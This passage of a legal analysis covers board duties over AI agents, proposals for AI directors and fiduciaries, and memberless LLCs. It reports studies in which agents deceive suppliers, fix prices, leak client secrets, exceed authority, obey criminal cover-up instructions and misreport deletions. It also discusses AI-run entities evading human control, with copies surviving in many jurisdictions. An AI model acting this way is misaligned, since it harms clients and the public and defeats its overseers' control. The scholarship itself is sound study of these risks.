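Published tests in which AI agents fixed prices and deceived suppliers are probably not, on their own, a warning sign to directors in the legal sense. The plaintiffs in *Stone* needed facts showing that the board knew AmSouth's own controls were inadequate, knew that illegal activity would result and chose to do nothing. A test of three models in a simulated street does not show that Harrow's board knew or did any of this. In the 2009 *Citigroup* case, shareholders relied on public signs that the market for risky mortgages was collapsing, and the Court of Chancery held that these did not show bad faith by the bank's directors.

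The evidence counts for more the more directly it concerns the company. Suppose the supplier writes to Harrow that, in tests, the model Harrow uses agreed prices with competitors under instructions much like Harrow's. The directors then know something specific about their own business. If the minutes record that they received the letter and did nothing, a shareholder would have a plausible claim.

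General evidence also matters to the other duties. It affects what a careful board would ask before approving an agent and what reporting system it could honestly consider adequate. It also weakens the assumption of honesty. Tests in which Opus 5.5 invented price histories are some reason to suspect deception, at least for a board that uses the same model. Directors who rely only on the agent's reports are in a worse position if they have read about these tests. Any rule that depends on what people knew therefore has a weakness, because it gives directors a reason to avoid reading about such tests.

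### Conflicts of interest and deliberate lawbreaking

A director who owns part of the company that sells the agent has an ordinary conflict of interest. Section 144(a) of the Delaware Code protects the deal from challenge over that conflict if any one of three things is true: disinterested directors approve it in good faith and without gross negligence, knowing the material facts; disinterested shareholders approve it in an informed and uncoerced vote; or it is fair to the company and its shareholders. If Voss, a Harrow director, owns a fifth of the supplier, he can disclose his stake and let the disinterested directors decide whether to buy.

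The greater danger comes after the purchase, because anyone who can adjust the agent can influence thousands of later decisions. Montagnani and Passador describe a director who tunes a supplier-rating system to favour firms linked to his own holdings, then presents the result as neutral optimisation. If Voss has Harrow's agent prefer a paint wholesaler he partly owns, that is ordinary self-dealing, and the approval of the original purchase would not excuse it. But it would be hard to spot, because no single order for paint would look suspicious. Montagnani and Passador propose that directors disclose any material influence over, or benefit from, the AI systems their company uses, which seems a small burden for the protection it offers.

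Voss might reply that an independent expert had certified the agent as neutral. Uebler (2010) argues in *Reinterpreting Section 141(e) of Delaware's General Corporation Law* that the section should protect even directors with a personal interest, if they relied on the expert reasonably and in good faith. On that view, the certificate would help Voss if he honestly believed it, but not if he had arranged the bias.

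A supplier may also design an agent to serve the supplier, for instance by steering Harrow towards the supplier's payment service, without any director gaining from it. Montagnani and Passador discuss this as a threat to loyalty. In Delaware it is more naturally a question of care, unless the directors know about the bias and leave it in place. Montagnani and Passador would also find disloyalty where directors *negligently* allow a system to favour the directors' interests. That would be a large change in Delaware, where the distinction between carelessness and disloyalty usually determines whether directors pay anything.

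A careful board should still investigate the supplier's conflict of interest. Montagnani and Passador cite *Del Monte* (2011), in which the Court of Chancery faulted directors for relying on conflicted financial advisers without questioning them properly. Harrow's directors could ask the supplier what else it sells and whether the agent ever recommends it.

The duty of loyalty also forbids directors to deliberately run a company unlawfully. Delaware lets people form corporations only for lawful business, and *Stone* repeats an earlier holding that a fiduciary who intends to break the law acts in bad faith. If Harrow's board learns that the agent is refusing refunds that customers are legally owed, and lets it continue because the fines would be smaller than the savings, the directors have breached their duty.

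A known error rate is a harder case. A haulage company with 3,000 drivers knows that some of them will speed, and this does not make its directors lawbreakers. But the company does not choose how often its drivers speed, whereas Harrow may be able to measure and adjust how often its agent breaks the law. Suppose a report shows that 2% of the agent's refusals are unlawful, and that Harrow could halve that rate for $200,000. Directors who decline in order to spend the money on a better fix probably do not intend the remaining violations. If they chose 2% because it was the most profitable rate, a court could reasonably conclude that they intended the violations.

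### Standards of care outside Delaware

The written standard for British directors is stricter. Section 174 of the Companies Act 2006 requires the care, skill and diligence of a reasonably diligent person, judged by what the role demands and by what the director knows. A software engineer on Harrow's board would therefore have to ask better questions about the agent than an accountant on the same board. Montagnani and Passador infer that every director now needs at least a basic ability to question AI.

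In the United Kingdom, a director can breach the duty of care through ordinary negligence, and section 232 of the Companies Act 2006 voids any provision that exempts a director from liability for it. In practice, the difference from Delaware is smaller than these rules alone would make it. Helleringer and Möslein (2025), in *AI & The Business Judgment Rule*, explain that the United States and Germany protect business decisions by an explicit rule, while in the United Kingdom and France procedural and evidentiary obstacles to recovery protect them. The company still has to decide to sue, or a shareholder has to get a court's permission to sue on its behalf.

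In Germany, § 93 of the Stock Corporation Act requires members of the managing board to act with the diligence of a prudent and conscientious manager, which the courts interpret as including duties to organise and monitor the business. If this diligence is disputed, the board members must prove it. That burden could decide a case about an AI agent if nobody recorded why the board trusted it. The missing record makes it harder for directors to defend themselves in Germany, whereas in Delaware it makes it harder for the shareholder to prove a claim.

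Section 180 of Australia's Corporations Act requires directors to act with the care and diligence of a reasonable person in their position, and includes an explicit business judgment rule. The corporate regulator can seek penalties for a breach, so enforcement does not depend on the board or the shareholders. In *Centro* (2011), directors had approved accounts that wrongly classified about A$1.5 billion of short-term debt as long-term. They had relied on staff and auditors, but the Federal Court held that they had to read and understand the accounts themselves. Section 189 presumes that a director's reliance on others is reasonable only if the director independently assessed the information. A board that forwarded an agent's figures to shareholders unread would struggle to meet the *Centro* standard or to rely on the section 189 presumption.

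South Africa's Companies Act of 2008 combines an objective standard of care with the director's own knowledge and experience, much as British law does. It also protects informed decisions that have a rational basis. King V, the governance code published by the country's Institute of Directors in 2025, includes AI among the technologies that boards should govern. The code is voluntary, but a court could use it as evidence of what careful directors do.

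### "AI due care"

Montagnani and Passador propose "AI due care" as an interpretation of the existing duty of care when algorithms inform or make a company's decisions. They start from the European Union's AI Act, which requires risk management, record-keeping and human oversight for systems used in sensitive areas such as hiring and credit. The Act does not regulate boards directly, but Montagnani and Passador expect it to influence what courts regard as careful supervision, even outside Europe.

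On this reading, directors need enough technical understanding to question a system, but they need not read its code. They should anticipate risks before deployment, keep checking the system afterwards, and ask whether it treats people fairly and whether those affected can challenge its decisions. Montagnani and Passador add that once AI becomes standard for analysing risk, failing to use it might itself be a breach, so even a cautious board may not be free to refuse it.

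They classify failures by how much the directors engaged with the system. "Procedural neglect" means missing controls and records. "Epistemic abdication" means accepting the system without asking how it works or where it fails, for example by trusting the seller's promises. "Structural complicity" means deliberately tolerating a known risk. Only structural complicity would clearly defeat an exculpation clause in Delaware. Harrow's directors could commit either of the other failures and pay no damages unless they knew they were neglecting their duty.

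Montagnani and Passador say they are not proposing a new duty, yet they call AI due care an "enhanced fiduciary standard" and want directors to know how their decision-making systems function. Matera asks less of directors, arguing that they need not understand a model's internal workings and that AI changes only the evidence by which they show good faith. The disagreement matters most when a board had sensible procedures but did not understand the agent. Its directors would be safe under Matera's standard but might lose the court's deference under Montagnani and Passador's.

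Requiring directors to understand an AI system exposes them to judgment in hindsight. Montagnani and Passador imagine a company whose system gradually moves staff from rural areas to cities. Profits rise and the board is pleased, but months later a parliamentary inquiry finds a pattern of exclusion, and the directors cannot explain how the system's parameters were set. Before the inquiry, they could have asked about dozens of possible side effects. A judge who already knows which one caused the trouble will find it hard to see the choice as they did, because the need to ask about rural areas now seems obvious.

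In *Stone*, the court rejected the attempt "to equate a bad outcome with bad faith", and Allen argued in *Caremark* that judges and juries second-guessing directors would harm investors in the long run. He also thought qualified people would be more willing to serve on boards if oversight liability was hard to prove.

Parts of AI due care survive this objection. A court can check whether anyone tested the agent, who was able to switch it off and how often the board saw figures from another source, without knowing how the agent's decisions turned out. But directors can also satisfy these requirements on paper. Montagnani and Passador themselves worry about what the sociologist Michael Power called "rituals of verification", in which documents take the place of judgment. Harrow's agent could draft the risk assessment, the directors' questions and the minutes recording that they asked them.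 The dissent from an algorithm's recommendations that Montagnani and Passador suggest boards document would be harder to fake, because a real reversal would also show up in Harrow's orders and prices.

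## Whether an AI agent could itself owe fiduciary duties

When Harrow's agent buys 40,000 unwanted patio heaters, a court looks only at what the human directors and officers did or failed to do. Several legal scholars would put a manager's duties on the agent as well. That is impossible today, because only a legal person can owe a duty, but a legislature could change the law. Whether it should depends partly on whether an agent can do what care and loyalty require, and partly on whether anyone can hold it to account when it does not. Someone can meet one of these conditions without meeting the other. A scrupulous trustee with no money performs her duties even though a court could recover nothing from her, and a court can make a rich embezzler pay after he breaks his.

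### The case for AI directors

*Artificial Fiduciaries* (Li 2024) proposes that AI systems serve as independent directors, the outside board members whom shareholders trust to judge management impartially. Li thinks truly independent humans are hard to find, and she expects AI directors to reduce agency costs, the losses owners suffer when managers put their own interests first. A company would train its AI director on past board decisions.

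Heminway's review, *Bots as Corporate Directors?* (2026), sets out the conditions Li attaches to AI directors. They would hold only a minority of board seats, and the law would require a certain number of human directors. The law would also set the AI directors' terms, contract renewals and voting rights, and let shareholders sue them.

AI directors can decide votes even when they are a minority of the board. On a board of five humans and two AI directors, if the humans split three to two, the AI directors decide the question by voting together, as two copies of one model probably would.

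Li would judge an AI director's care by the quality of its training data, how the company selects and evaluates it, and whether its output meets the usual standard of conduct. Loyalty would require impartial programmers, varied data and respect for the company's secrets. Most of these requirements fall on the people who build and choose the AI director. If it favours an overpriced takeover because its training data was skewed, the person who chose the data fell short.

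Resnick's *The Independence Illusion* takes the argument from independence furthest. Jack Dorsey's company Block paid about $300 million for a struggling music service owned by his friend Jay-Z. A Delaware court called this a terrible business decision but dismissed the shareholders' suit because friendship alone does not disqualify a director. Yet in *Sandys v. Pincus*, co-ownership of a private plane was enough to cast doubt on a director's independence, and in *Tornetta v. Musk* the court pointed to family holidays and large shared investments. Resnick concludes that judges decide these cases by impression, and that only a director without friends or a career can be truly independent. To the objection that AI inherits its designers' biases, Resnick replies that engineers can find and correct those biases but cannot do the same for a director's friendships.

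This is a fair criticism of human boards, but it doesn't address who would choose the AI director. Resnick himself cites the observation that independent directors rarely get their seats without management's approval. Management would presumably have a say in choosing the software too, and it could test the candidates first. A chief executive could run six models on last year's pay proposals and pick the most agreeable one instead of seeking a board seat for a friend. An AI director might also lack independence from the agent it supervises if both run on the same model, as Claudius and its AI chief executive did.

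In *Beyond Human Oversight*, Daeenabi (2025) proposes letting each corporation decide whether to have AI directors, alongside human directors and directors that are themselves companies. Daeenabi argues that AI directors can help in ways humans cannot, that the usual arguments for requiring human directors fail, and that letting corporations choose fits American ideals of free enterprise. Freedom of contract is a good answer to investors, who can buy other shares, but not to people who never agreed to the arrangement, such as a cyclist hit by the company's van.

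*Codifying Command* (Kelley, 2026) also argues that AI should have a full vote beside human directors. It suggests three routes that need no new statute: a power of attorney, a company that serves as a "wrapper" for the AI, and bylaws that delegate decisions to it. The rules on delegation would limit all three. Each might give an agent influence, but none would place a duty on it.

Heminway is still not convinced that AI directors are ready to serve on boards, but asks how much they would differ from the public AI tools that directors already consult. The main difference is that an AI director would have a vote. A tool's bad advice does no damage unless a human adopts it, whereas an AI director's vote could carry a motion that most of the human directors opposed.

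### What an AI manager would need

*Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?* (Rhee, 2025) considers several roles that an AI system could hold if the law made it a legal person: company director, officer, partner, or member or manager of an LLC. Rhee thinks the law should grant legal personhood only to a system that is already a person in fact, which he calls "ontological personhood", and that would create more value as a manager than as a tool.

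Under Rhee's four tests, the system must be able to distinguish itself from everything else, think without humans controlling each step, learn as it pursues its assigned goals, and act on what it has learned. None of these requires feelings or a conscience. The system also needs a clear boundary, so a program that anyone can download and alter, or that outsiders control, would not qualify. He expects copies of a commercial model to become distinct as each learns from its own firm.

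Luna, the agent that runs Andon Market, arguably meets much of this already. It plans, chooses and acts without step-by-step direction, although it lost track of its own staff handbook. It is harder to determine where one agent ends and another begins. If a supplier replaces the model behind Harrow's agent, it is unclear whether the same manager is still in place, or whether the new one is responsible for the old one's decisions about the heaters.

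Rhee thinks a system that passed these tests would be a better fiduciary than a person. The core of the duty is simple: a fiduciary must act with care, avoid conflicts of interest, take no unearned profit, obey the law and not set out to harm the firm. Cases become complicated because people want money and hide their motives. An AI manager would have no use for wealth, so it would need no salary and have no reason to steal.

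Rhee is probably right that AI would escape greed. Harrow's agent, for example, has no brother-in-law whose paint business it could favor. But Rhee also says AI would escape carelessness, bad faith and hidden motives, and the record of AI shopkeepers is evidence against this. Claudius sold tungsten cubes without checking their cost, and Opus 5.5 deceived its suppliers, though not for its own financial gain. Rhee's prediction assumes "proper training, and installation of priorities", which amounts to assuming that the agent is aligned. A misaligned agent has a conflict of interest even if it isn't seeking money, because it is pursuing something other than the firm's good.

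Rhee would still bar AI from serving as a corporate director or officer. He argues that corporations are too important to society to be run by AI, and that running one involves moral choices, such as Johnson & Johnson's decision in 1982 to recall all its Tylenol after a poisoner killed several customers. He calls an AI manager "a moral blackbox" and says that after a scandal like Enron's, the public wants to know which people were responsible. He would allow AI managers in private partnerships and LLCs, but not in very large ones, and suggests $10 billion in assets, $1 billion in net assets and 5,000 employees as reasonable limits.

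Rhee accepts that the line between corporations and other firms is easy to get round. A corporation could own an LLC that an AI system manages. Harrow could move its 200 shops into such a subsidiary, if it stayed within the size limits, and keep a human board for the parent. The group would have people at the top, but they might be no closer to the decisions than Harrow's directors are now.

### Knowing a duty and acting on it

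Fiduciary duty might help guide an AI agent even if no court could enforce it. In *Large Language Models as Fiduciaries*, Nay (2023) imagines an investor who tells an agent to maximise her wealth at retirement. The agent might gamble everything, or make her rich in assets she cannot sell. Nobody can list every such mistake in advance, but an instruction to "serve as a fiduciary" would rule out many of them if the agent understood it.

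To test that understanding, Nay began with more than 18,000 American court opinions that mentioned a breach of fiduciary duty and narrowed them to just over 500. An OpenAI model broke each opinion into situations, actions and the court's view of each action. In one example, a bank left members of its staff pension plan in expensive funds when cheaper ones offered the same service, and the court viewed this negatively. Nay then gave that model and two others only the situation and the action, and asked each to predict the court's view.

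OpenAI's newest model at the time scored 78%, its predecessor 73%, and a smaller model from 2020 only 27%. Giving the same answer every time would have scored about 50%, but a model could score lower because it was allowed to answer "unsure", which was never correct. The 78% may overstate the newest model's ability, since that model had also prepared the test data. Nay called the study a first step, and models have improved a great deal since. Even a high score would show only that a model can recognise a breach, which a dishonest trustee can also do.

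Later studies are less encouraging than Nay's trend suggested. *FinTrust* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven models on financial tasks, and all of them fell short on fiduciary alignment and disclosure. *Faithful Delegates?* (Liu, 2026) examined conduct by having seventeen models released in 2025 and 2026 negotiate refunds, medical bills and sales for a simulated client. The client set a limit, told the agent when to ask before accepting, and often had facts or documents to protect. The other side followed fixed rules, so every model faced the same opponent.

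A model succeeded if it reached the right outcome without acting disloyally, exceeding its authority or breaching the client's confidence. The best model succeeded in 75% of negotiations and the worst in 6%. A simple program written for the test succeeded in 92%. Of the 13,755 agreements that the models reached, 48% involved at least one breach. Liu also recorded lapses in candour and diligence but did not count them against success.

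| Duty | Failure | Share of negotiations, from best model to worst |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | Accepted terms worse than the client's limit | 1% to 26% |
| Obedience | Made a deal or shared a document without the required approval | 2% to 23% |
| Confidentiality | Told the other side the client's limit | 2% to 80% |
| Candour | Asked the client to approve an amount nobody had offered | 0% to 27% |
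| Diligence | Did not take the matter higher when an institution refused to move | 25% to 93% of such refusals |

The models were much better at respecting a limit than at keeping it secret. In one dispute with an internet provider, the model with the best overall score asked for $165 but mentioned that its client would accept $145, which is what she got.

Liu then gave one of the models a checklist of fiduciary duties, which made no significant difference to its success. Software designed to block unauthorised deals worked better with that model and stopped nearly all of them, though it could not stop the model from giving away secrets.

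These results are weak evidence about the best current agents. Liu tested only models whose weights anyone can download, ran them with little or no extended reasoning, and had them bargain on behalf of consumers. A frontier model running a company would probably make such slips less often, but it would have far more chances to make them.

The gap between knowledge and action also appears in agents at work. *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents* (Cheong, Hua and colleagues) describes an agent that recognised it should consult its owner before granting somebody else's request, but granted it anyway. Another could explain the danger of leaving programs running indefinitely, but did nothing about the ones it had started. A human director who acted this way would appear to be consciously disregarding a duty, which Delaware law treats as disloyalty. An agent may do so only because what it can say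 it knows has little influence on what it does.

Loyalty also includes obeying the law, and models differ sharply in whether they do. *I must delete the evidence* (2026) reports an experiment in which 16 models were told to protect a company's profits, which meant covering up fraud and violence. Twelve followed the criminal instructions at least half the time, and seven did so systematically. Claude Sonnet 3.5, Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and GPT-5.2 resisted. Sonnet 3.5 was among the older models, so the difference probably comes more from training than from capability. A company could therefore reasonably ask for evidence of how an agent responds to criminal instructions before letting it manage anything.

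### Holding an agent to its duties

Rhee (2026), in *Do AIs Dream of Electric Duties?*, argues that an AI agent should not manage a firm unless there is some way to apply duty and accountability to it, even if it usually performs well. Rhee sees no reason to exempt a manager from the law's minimum standard just because it is software.

Under existing law, courts meet this requirement by looking for a human being. In *USACafes* (1991), a corporation managed a limited partnership, and investors alleged that the corporation's directors had taken side payments to sell the partnership's assets too cheaply. The Court of Chancery let the investors sue the directors, although only the corporation was formally the manager. Rhee points out that an AI manager with its own legal status would have no such person behind it.

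Rhee's 2026 solution relies heavily on the owners, who would write fiduciary duties into a contract, reserve certain matters for their own approval, monitor the agent and keep the power to remove it. He treats misalignment as another case of a manager departing from the owners' interests. Owners would have a reason to keep monitoring the agent because they could be liable to outsiders. This might work in a small firm with attentive owners, but it is much less convincing when an owner bought the agent to avoid overseeing management.

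The easiest objection to answer is that an AI manager has no assets. In an earlier article, Rhee proposes combining insurance with a compulsory fund, financed by the firm or by all firms that use AI managers. He doubts that insurance alone would be enough, because insurers have little experience of the risk and would cap their payouts. The fund suits outsiders, such as a customer burned by a faulty heater, but works badly for the company's own claims. If Harrow sued its AI manager over the $6 million heater order and collected from a fund that only Harrow had paid into, it would be paying itself. An industry fund would avoid this by making other firms share the loss, but they would then want a say in how Harrow chose its agent.

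Money in a fund does not deter the agent, because the agent has nothing of its own to lose. The usual reply is that a company doesn't need to deter software it can correct. Rhee wants a federal rule, which no contract could override, letting a majority of the other managers, partners or members remove an AI manager. A supplier could also retrain it. Retraining may be more thorough than punishment, since a fined director can return to old habits. But removal and retraining happen only after somebody notices the problem, and Harrow can usually remove the agent without outside help but not retrain it.

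If correction replaces deterrence, Cheong and colleagues argue, the duty becomes a design specification that people must work out beforehand, rather than a standard for an agent's judgment. This is difficult because the duty is valuable for covering what nobody foresaw. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (2023) shows why. It defines a system's loyalty as alignment with the best interests of those it serves, so if the system serves many people, its designers must combine their interests. Harrow's shareholders disagree about how much profit to give up for safer ladders, and its directors currently settle such questions as they arise.

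The supplier may also have built its own interests into the agent. Cheong and colleagues cite a study of 23 models in which most recommended sponsored products over cheaper equivalents and hid the sponsorship. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) warns that a deploying company's secret instructions may override what the user wants. Harrow is in a better position than a consumer because it writes many of its agent's instructions, but it does not control the agent's training. Li and Resnick would rely on impartial programmers and on audits. An auditor could offer the agent two payment services, one of them the supplier's and more expensive, and see which it picks. Such tests find only the biases that someone thinks to test for, and they need repeating whenever the model changes.

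Complete loyalty to the user could be dangerous as well. Cheong and colleagues fear an agent that ignores its supplier's safety rules because its user tells it to. This is less of a problem in company law, because a director's duty of loyalty already excludes breaking the law for profit. Engineers can set a similar limit. *Loyal Agents* (2026) describes a way to train agents to protect their users' private information in negotiations, but puts truthfulness, legal duties and safety first.

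Accountability also requires evidence. Cheong and colleagues describe an agent that told a researcher it had deleted some names, when it had removed them from a file but still held them in its working memory. They add that the reasoning a model writes out may not be how it reached its answer, and that developers design most current logs for fixing faults rather than assigning responsibility. Better logs would settle many disputes about what an agent did. Liu's checks for unauthorised deals, for example, needed only a record of the negotiation. Bad faith is harder to prove because it depends on why the agent acted. Human directors also give unreliable accounts of their motives, so courts infer those motives from conduct, but judges can draw on a lifetime's experience of people that they lack with AI agents.

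The same lack of experience affects the duty of care. A court judges a surgeon or a broker against others in the profession, but Cheong and colleagues observe that AI agents have no profession. Tests of skill do not yet provide a substitute standard. *Can LLMs Be CEOs?* (2026) tests how well models reallocate a simulated company's resources, but human executives have not yet attempted the same problems. A court could instead ask what a careful human manager would have done. That standard is enough to find a breach in a case like the 40,000 patio heaters. It is less useful for judging an agent that outperforms any human for eleven months and then makes a mistake no human would make.

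Another answer is to put the duties on whoever deploys the system. Marks's *AI Fiduciaries and the Law* proposes this for AI that people use in place of a doctor, lawyer or other fiduciary. The scope of the duties would depend partly on how the system presents itself. The proposal would work well if a supplier sold Harrow a "chief executive" as a service and operated it from its own offices, because the supplier would have assets and could control the agent. But if Harrow deployed the agent itself, the company would owe the duties to itself, and a shareholder with a complaint would again have to sue its human directors and officers.

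## Legal entities that can exist without a human manager

If an AI agent mismanages Harrow, a shareholder can sue the human directors, but an American limited liability company (LLC) may have no directors to sue. Like a corporation, an LLC is a legal person whose owners have limited liability, but it does not need a board. Its owners, called members, use a private contract, the operating agreement, to decide who runs the company. They can run it themselves or appoint a manager, which may be another company.

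Legislators put few limits on what the agreement may contain. In Delaware's LLC statute, the stated policy is to give "the maximum effect to the principle of freedom of contract". Shawn Bayern, a law professor at Florida State University, writes in *Autonomous Legal Entities are Already Possible Under American Law* (2019) that an LLC could copy the structure of the US government, with a two-chamber board, an executive and a separate group to settle disputes.

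An operating agreement can also give legal effect to the output of a computer program. Under some existing agreements, the company pays its owners according to a formula that software calculates and nobody understands in detail. Bayern would extend this to an agreement under which the company buys, sells and hires as an AI agent decides.

Such an agreement does not legally make the agent a manager. The Wyoming Secretary of State's *Wyoming Limited Liability Company Act and Close LLC Supplement* (2021) defines a manager as a "person", which an agent is not. But the agent does not need to be a manager, because the LLC is the legal person and its own agreement commits it to act on the agent's decisions. A ban on appointing AI managers, like the one proposed in Ohio, might therefore not cover an agreement that appoints nobody.

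Bayern's construction removes the LLC's single human member, who could otherwise rewrite the operating agreement, switch off the AI agent and keep the money.

### Bayern's memberless LLC

Bayern first described the technique in 2014 and defends it in *Are Autonomous Entities Possible?* (2019). Suppose that Ortega owns some vending machines and the software that runs them. She would take four steps:

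1. She forms an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. She has the LLC adopt an operating agreement that commits it to do what the software decides, within any limits she writes in.
3. She transfers the machines, the computers and the rights in the software to the LLC.
4. She withdraws, leaving the LLC with no members.

The LLC now owns the business, and nobody has a right to direct it from the inside. It can pay a contractor to refill the machines, sign a supply contract or sue a customer. The software could be simple, though Bayern thinks it would need to be able to hire a lawyer, because a company that ignores a lawsuit loses by default. Ortega could also retain in advance a lawyer whose only power is to defend the company.

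The main dispute is over the last step, because LLC statutes commonly dissolve a company that has had no members for a certain time. The Revised Uniform Limited Liability Company Act, a model law on which more than twenty states base their statutes, sets the period at 90 consecutive days in § 701(a)(3). Bayern argues that an operating agreement can change that period. The act's list of rules that no agreement may alter includes dissolution by a court or by the state but not the 90-day rule. On that reading, Ortega could set the period at 900 years. New York's § 701(a)(4) is more explicit, allowing 180 days "or such other period as is provided for in the operating agreement". Virginia sets no default period.

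Matthew Scherer argues in *Of Wild Beasts and Digital Analogues* (2018) that an LLC without members is no longer an LLC. New York defines an LLC as an organisation "of one or more persons", and LLC statutes generally assign management to members or managers. Scherer thinks courts would reject Bayern's result as absurd even if the statutes' wording allowed it.

Bayern replies that New York's definition applies only "unless the context otherwise requires", and that the section on dissolution plainly lets a company survive for a while without members. The uniform act also allows lawyers to form "shelf" companies, which have no members until a client needs a company. To answer the charge of absurdity, he imagines a robot whose LLC buys a house for $350,000. Eight months later, the house is worth $390,000 and the neighbours discover that a robot controls the LLC. It is unclear what claim the neighbours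 would have, or what a court should do with the house when the seller already has the money.

Bayern's position on definitions is the stronger one, but his reading of the dissolution rules is less secure. Those rules give a company time to find a new member, for example after its only owner dies, and a court could hold that an agreement may extend that time but not remove the need to find one. The house example also favors Bayern because nobody in it has a serious grievance. If one of Ortega's machines electrocuted a customer and the LLC could not pay, the customer's family would have good reason to argue that the company had dissolved years earlier, or that Ortega still owned it.

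A dissolved LLC still exists, keeps its property and can sue while someone winds up its affairs, which may take years. Bayern considers this an advantage of the technique. But the uniform act lets the last member's legal representative take charge of the winding-up, so a human could regain control.

### Members who cannot interfere

Ortega could avoid the question of whether a memberless LLC is lawful by forming two LLCs, making each the only member of the other, and then leaving both. Each company would have a member, as the statutes call for, but neither would have a human member. Corporation statutes restrict such circular ownership by stopping a subsidiary from voting its parent's shares, but LLC statutes typically do not. In *Algorithmic Entities*, LoPucki (2018) doubts that a memberless LLC is lawful in New York or under the uniform act, but accepts that a pair of LLCs would work under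 both.

Another method keeps human members but makes them powerless. In Bayern's example, a founder pays 1,000 strangers a small sum each to join an LLC whose operating agreement requires 990 votes for any change. The founder then pays 20 of them to promise to vote against every proposal, so none can get more than 980 votes. Courts can dissolve a deadlocked LLC if a member asks, but they rarely do. A New York appeals court has held that deadlock justifies dissolution only if the company cannot operate under its agreement, and an LLC run by a competent AI agent would be operating as planned.

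Anyone using these techniques needs only one state with favourable law, because American courts apply the law of the state where a company was formed to its internal governance. The techniques are also hard to detect because operating agreements are private.

LoPucki tried something similar with a corporation. He formed BA 230 Corporation in Delaware with a charter that gave it no board and made BA 230 LLC its manager. The Delaware Secretary of State accepted the filing, so a founder can register such a company. But a filing office does not decide whether a charter is valid, and nobody has asked a court to decide.

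### Britain, Germany and Switzerland

*Company Law and Autonomous Systems*, by Bayern, Burri and colleagues, looks for similar legal gaps in three European countries. A British company must have a human director, but a limited liability partnership (LLP) has no board. It needs two members, and both may be companies. The members could agree that the LLP will follow an autonomous system's decisions, and then handle only formalities such as approving the accounts. If the members are British companies, however, each still needs a human director.

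The members might also all withdraw at the same time. British law makes a member liable for the debts of an LLP that it knowingly carries on alone for more than six months, but in this case no member would be left to be liable. Bayern and colleagues doubt that the arrangement would last. A creditor could ask a court to wind up the LLP, and the registrar could eventually strike it off because nobody could sign its accounts.

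German lawyers have argued since 1915 about whether a GmbH, the German equivalent of an LLC, can survive without members. A GmbH can lose its last member by inheriting its own shares, for example. The prevailing view is that a memberless GmbH may continue only until it is dissolved. One of the main objections to letting it survive longer is that it has no body able to make decisions, and Bayern and colleagues point out that an AI system could make them. But the GmbH statute requires directors to be natural persons, so a human would still have to serve as a director.

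Swiss companies need both a member and a human in top management, and they cannot own each other in a circle. A Swiss foundation has no members and may run a business, but the government requires at least three human trustees, and a public authority supervises it permanently. Swiss law lets an autonomous system make management decisions. The directors might be liable as if they had made those decisions themselves, though a shareholder could promise to reimburse a director who was willing to do nothing.

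| Entity | Can it exist without members? | Must a human hold office? |
|---|---|---|
| US LLC | For a limited time, or longer if the agreement can extend it | No express requirement |
| UK LLP | Perhaps, until a creditor or the registrar acts | No, since both members may be companies |
| German GmbH | Only until dissolution, on the prevailing view | Yes, every director is human |
| Swiss stock corporation or GmbH | No | Yes, at least one |
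| Swiss foundation | Yes, it never has members | Yes, at least three trustees |

### Whether the missing human matters

Bayern sees little danger in these entities. An AI system can already do business through any person or company willing to cooperate with it, so removing the last human gives it few new abilities.

LoPucki thinks legal entities without human managers would greatly increase the risk of an AI catastrophe. Software with no legal identity can extort bitcoin, but it cannot rent a warehouse, open a bank account or sue a supplier. It could pose as a human, but someone might find out. An LLC would give it a genuine legal identity, and it could send different people to meetings without raising suspicion. LoPucki expects such entities to do best in crime, where having nobody to imprison helps most.

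LoPucki replies to Bayern that a human collaborator has limits that software lacks. Even an unscrupulous person would refuse to do some things, and could fear prison or the disapproval of friends. A person also cannot be copied. He imagines ten jurisdictions that are each 90% likely to ban such entities. An agent with a copy in each would have one surviving copy on average. If the ten decisions were independent, the chance of at least one copy surviving would be about 65%.

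The collaborator may matter less than LoPucki supposes. Hale approved everything an agent sent him, so he would have stopped very little. But prosecutors could threaten Hale, and he could turn the agent off if he became frightened enough. A memberless LLC has nobody prosecutors can pressure in this way, so it removes a check on the agent even if it gives the agent no new powers.

LoPucki also doubts that governments would stop it. They compete to sell company registrations, which supplied about 27% of Delaware's budget in 2004, and a company can switch its registration to a more permissive jurisdiction without moving its operations. Most US states did not record who owned the companies they registered. A 2021 law required companies to report their owners to the federal government, but in March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States, so LoPucki's concern about anonymity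 remains largely valid.

Daniel Gervais and John Nay started from the same gap in LLC law in a 2023 essay in *Science*. According to Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez (2026), the essay claims that nothing in several states' laws "clearly prevents" an AI agent from operating a company with no human in charge, which is weaker than saying that those laws permit it. In a newspaper article, Gervais and Nay propose teaching AI systems to obey the law. That would help with LoPucki's criminals only if their creators wanted law-abiding software. Many models also followed criminal instructions in tests, which suggests that developers still had work to do. Nay now has a commercial interest in the question because he is chief executive of Norm Ai, which is working with Delaware on its draft law for AI-managed companies.

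### Statutes for organisations run by code

Some legislatures have written rules for companies run partly by software, though they had blockchains in mind rather than AI agents. A blockchain is a shared record kept by many computers, and a smart contract is a program on it that acts automatically when set conditions are met. A decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO) uses smart contracts to carry out its members' decisions. For example, if the members vote to pay a programmer, a smart contract releases the money.

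Vermont authorised LLCs governed "in whole or in part" through blockchain technology. Wyoming went further with the Wyoming Legislature's *Enrolled Act No. 73, Senate* (2021), which let a DAO register as an LLC and call itself either "member managed" or "algorithmically managed". Smart contracts could run an algorithmically managed DAO, but Dilendorf's law firm guide, *DAO Lawyers*, says this option was available only if someone could update those contracts. *Autonomous Corporate Personhood* (Reyes, 2021) describes several states as changing their law to accommodate businesses that operate entirely through code.

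Wyoming law now treats the software of a decentralized autonomous organization (DAO) as a means by which its members manage it. The Wyoming Legislature's *2022 Wyoming Statutes* requires a DAO's founding document to explain how it will be managed "by the members", including how much of the management will be algorithmic. Under *Wyo. Stat. § 17-31-114*, a DAO dissolves if all its members withdraw, if it takes no action for a year, or if it is "no longer under the control of at least one (1) natural person".

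This rule blocks Bayern's construction for a Wyoming DAO, but it has two gaps. "Control" might mean actually directing the company or only having the power to do so, and under the second reading, a human who never looks at what the agent does would still count as in control. The rule also applies only to companies that register as DAOs, so Ortega could avoid it by forming an ordinary Wyoming LLC.

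Tennessee adopted a similar law in 2022 that lets a company choose to be managed by its members or by a smart contract. Utah's 2023 law created a separate kind of entity for DAOs instead of adapting the LLC. Both states have also passed laws against AI personhood, but those laws do not directly prevent code from running a company, because a court can recognise the company as a legal person without recognising the software as one.

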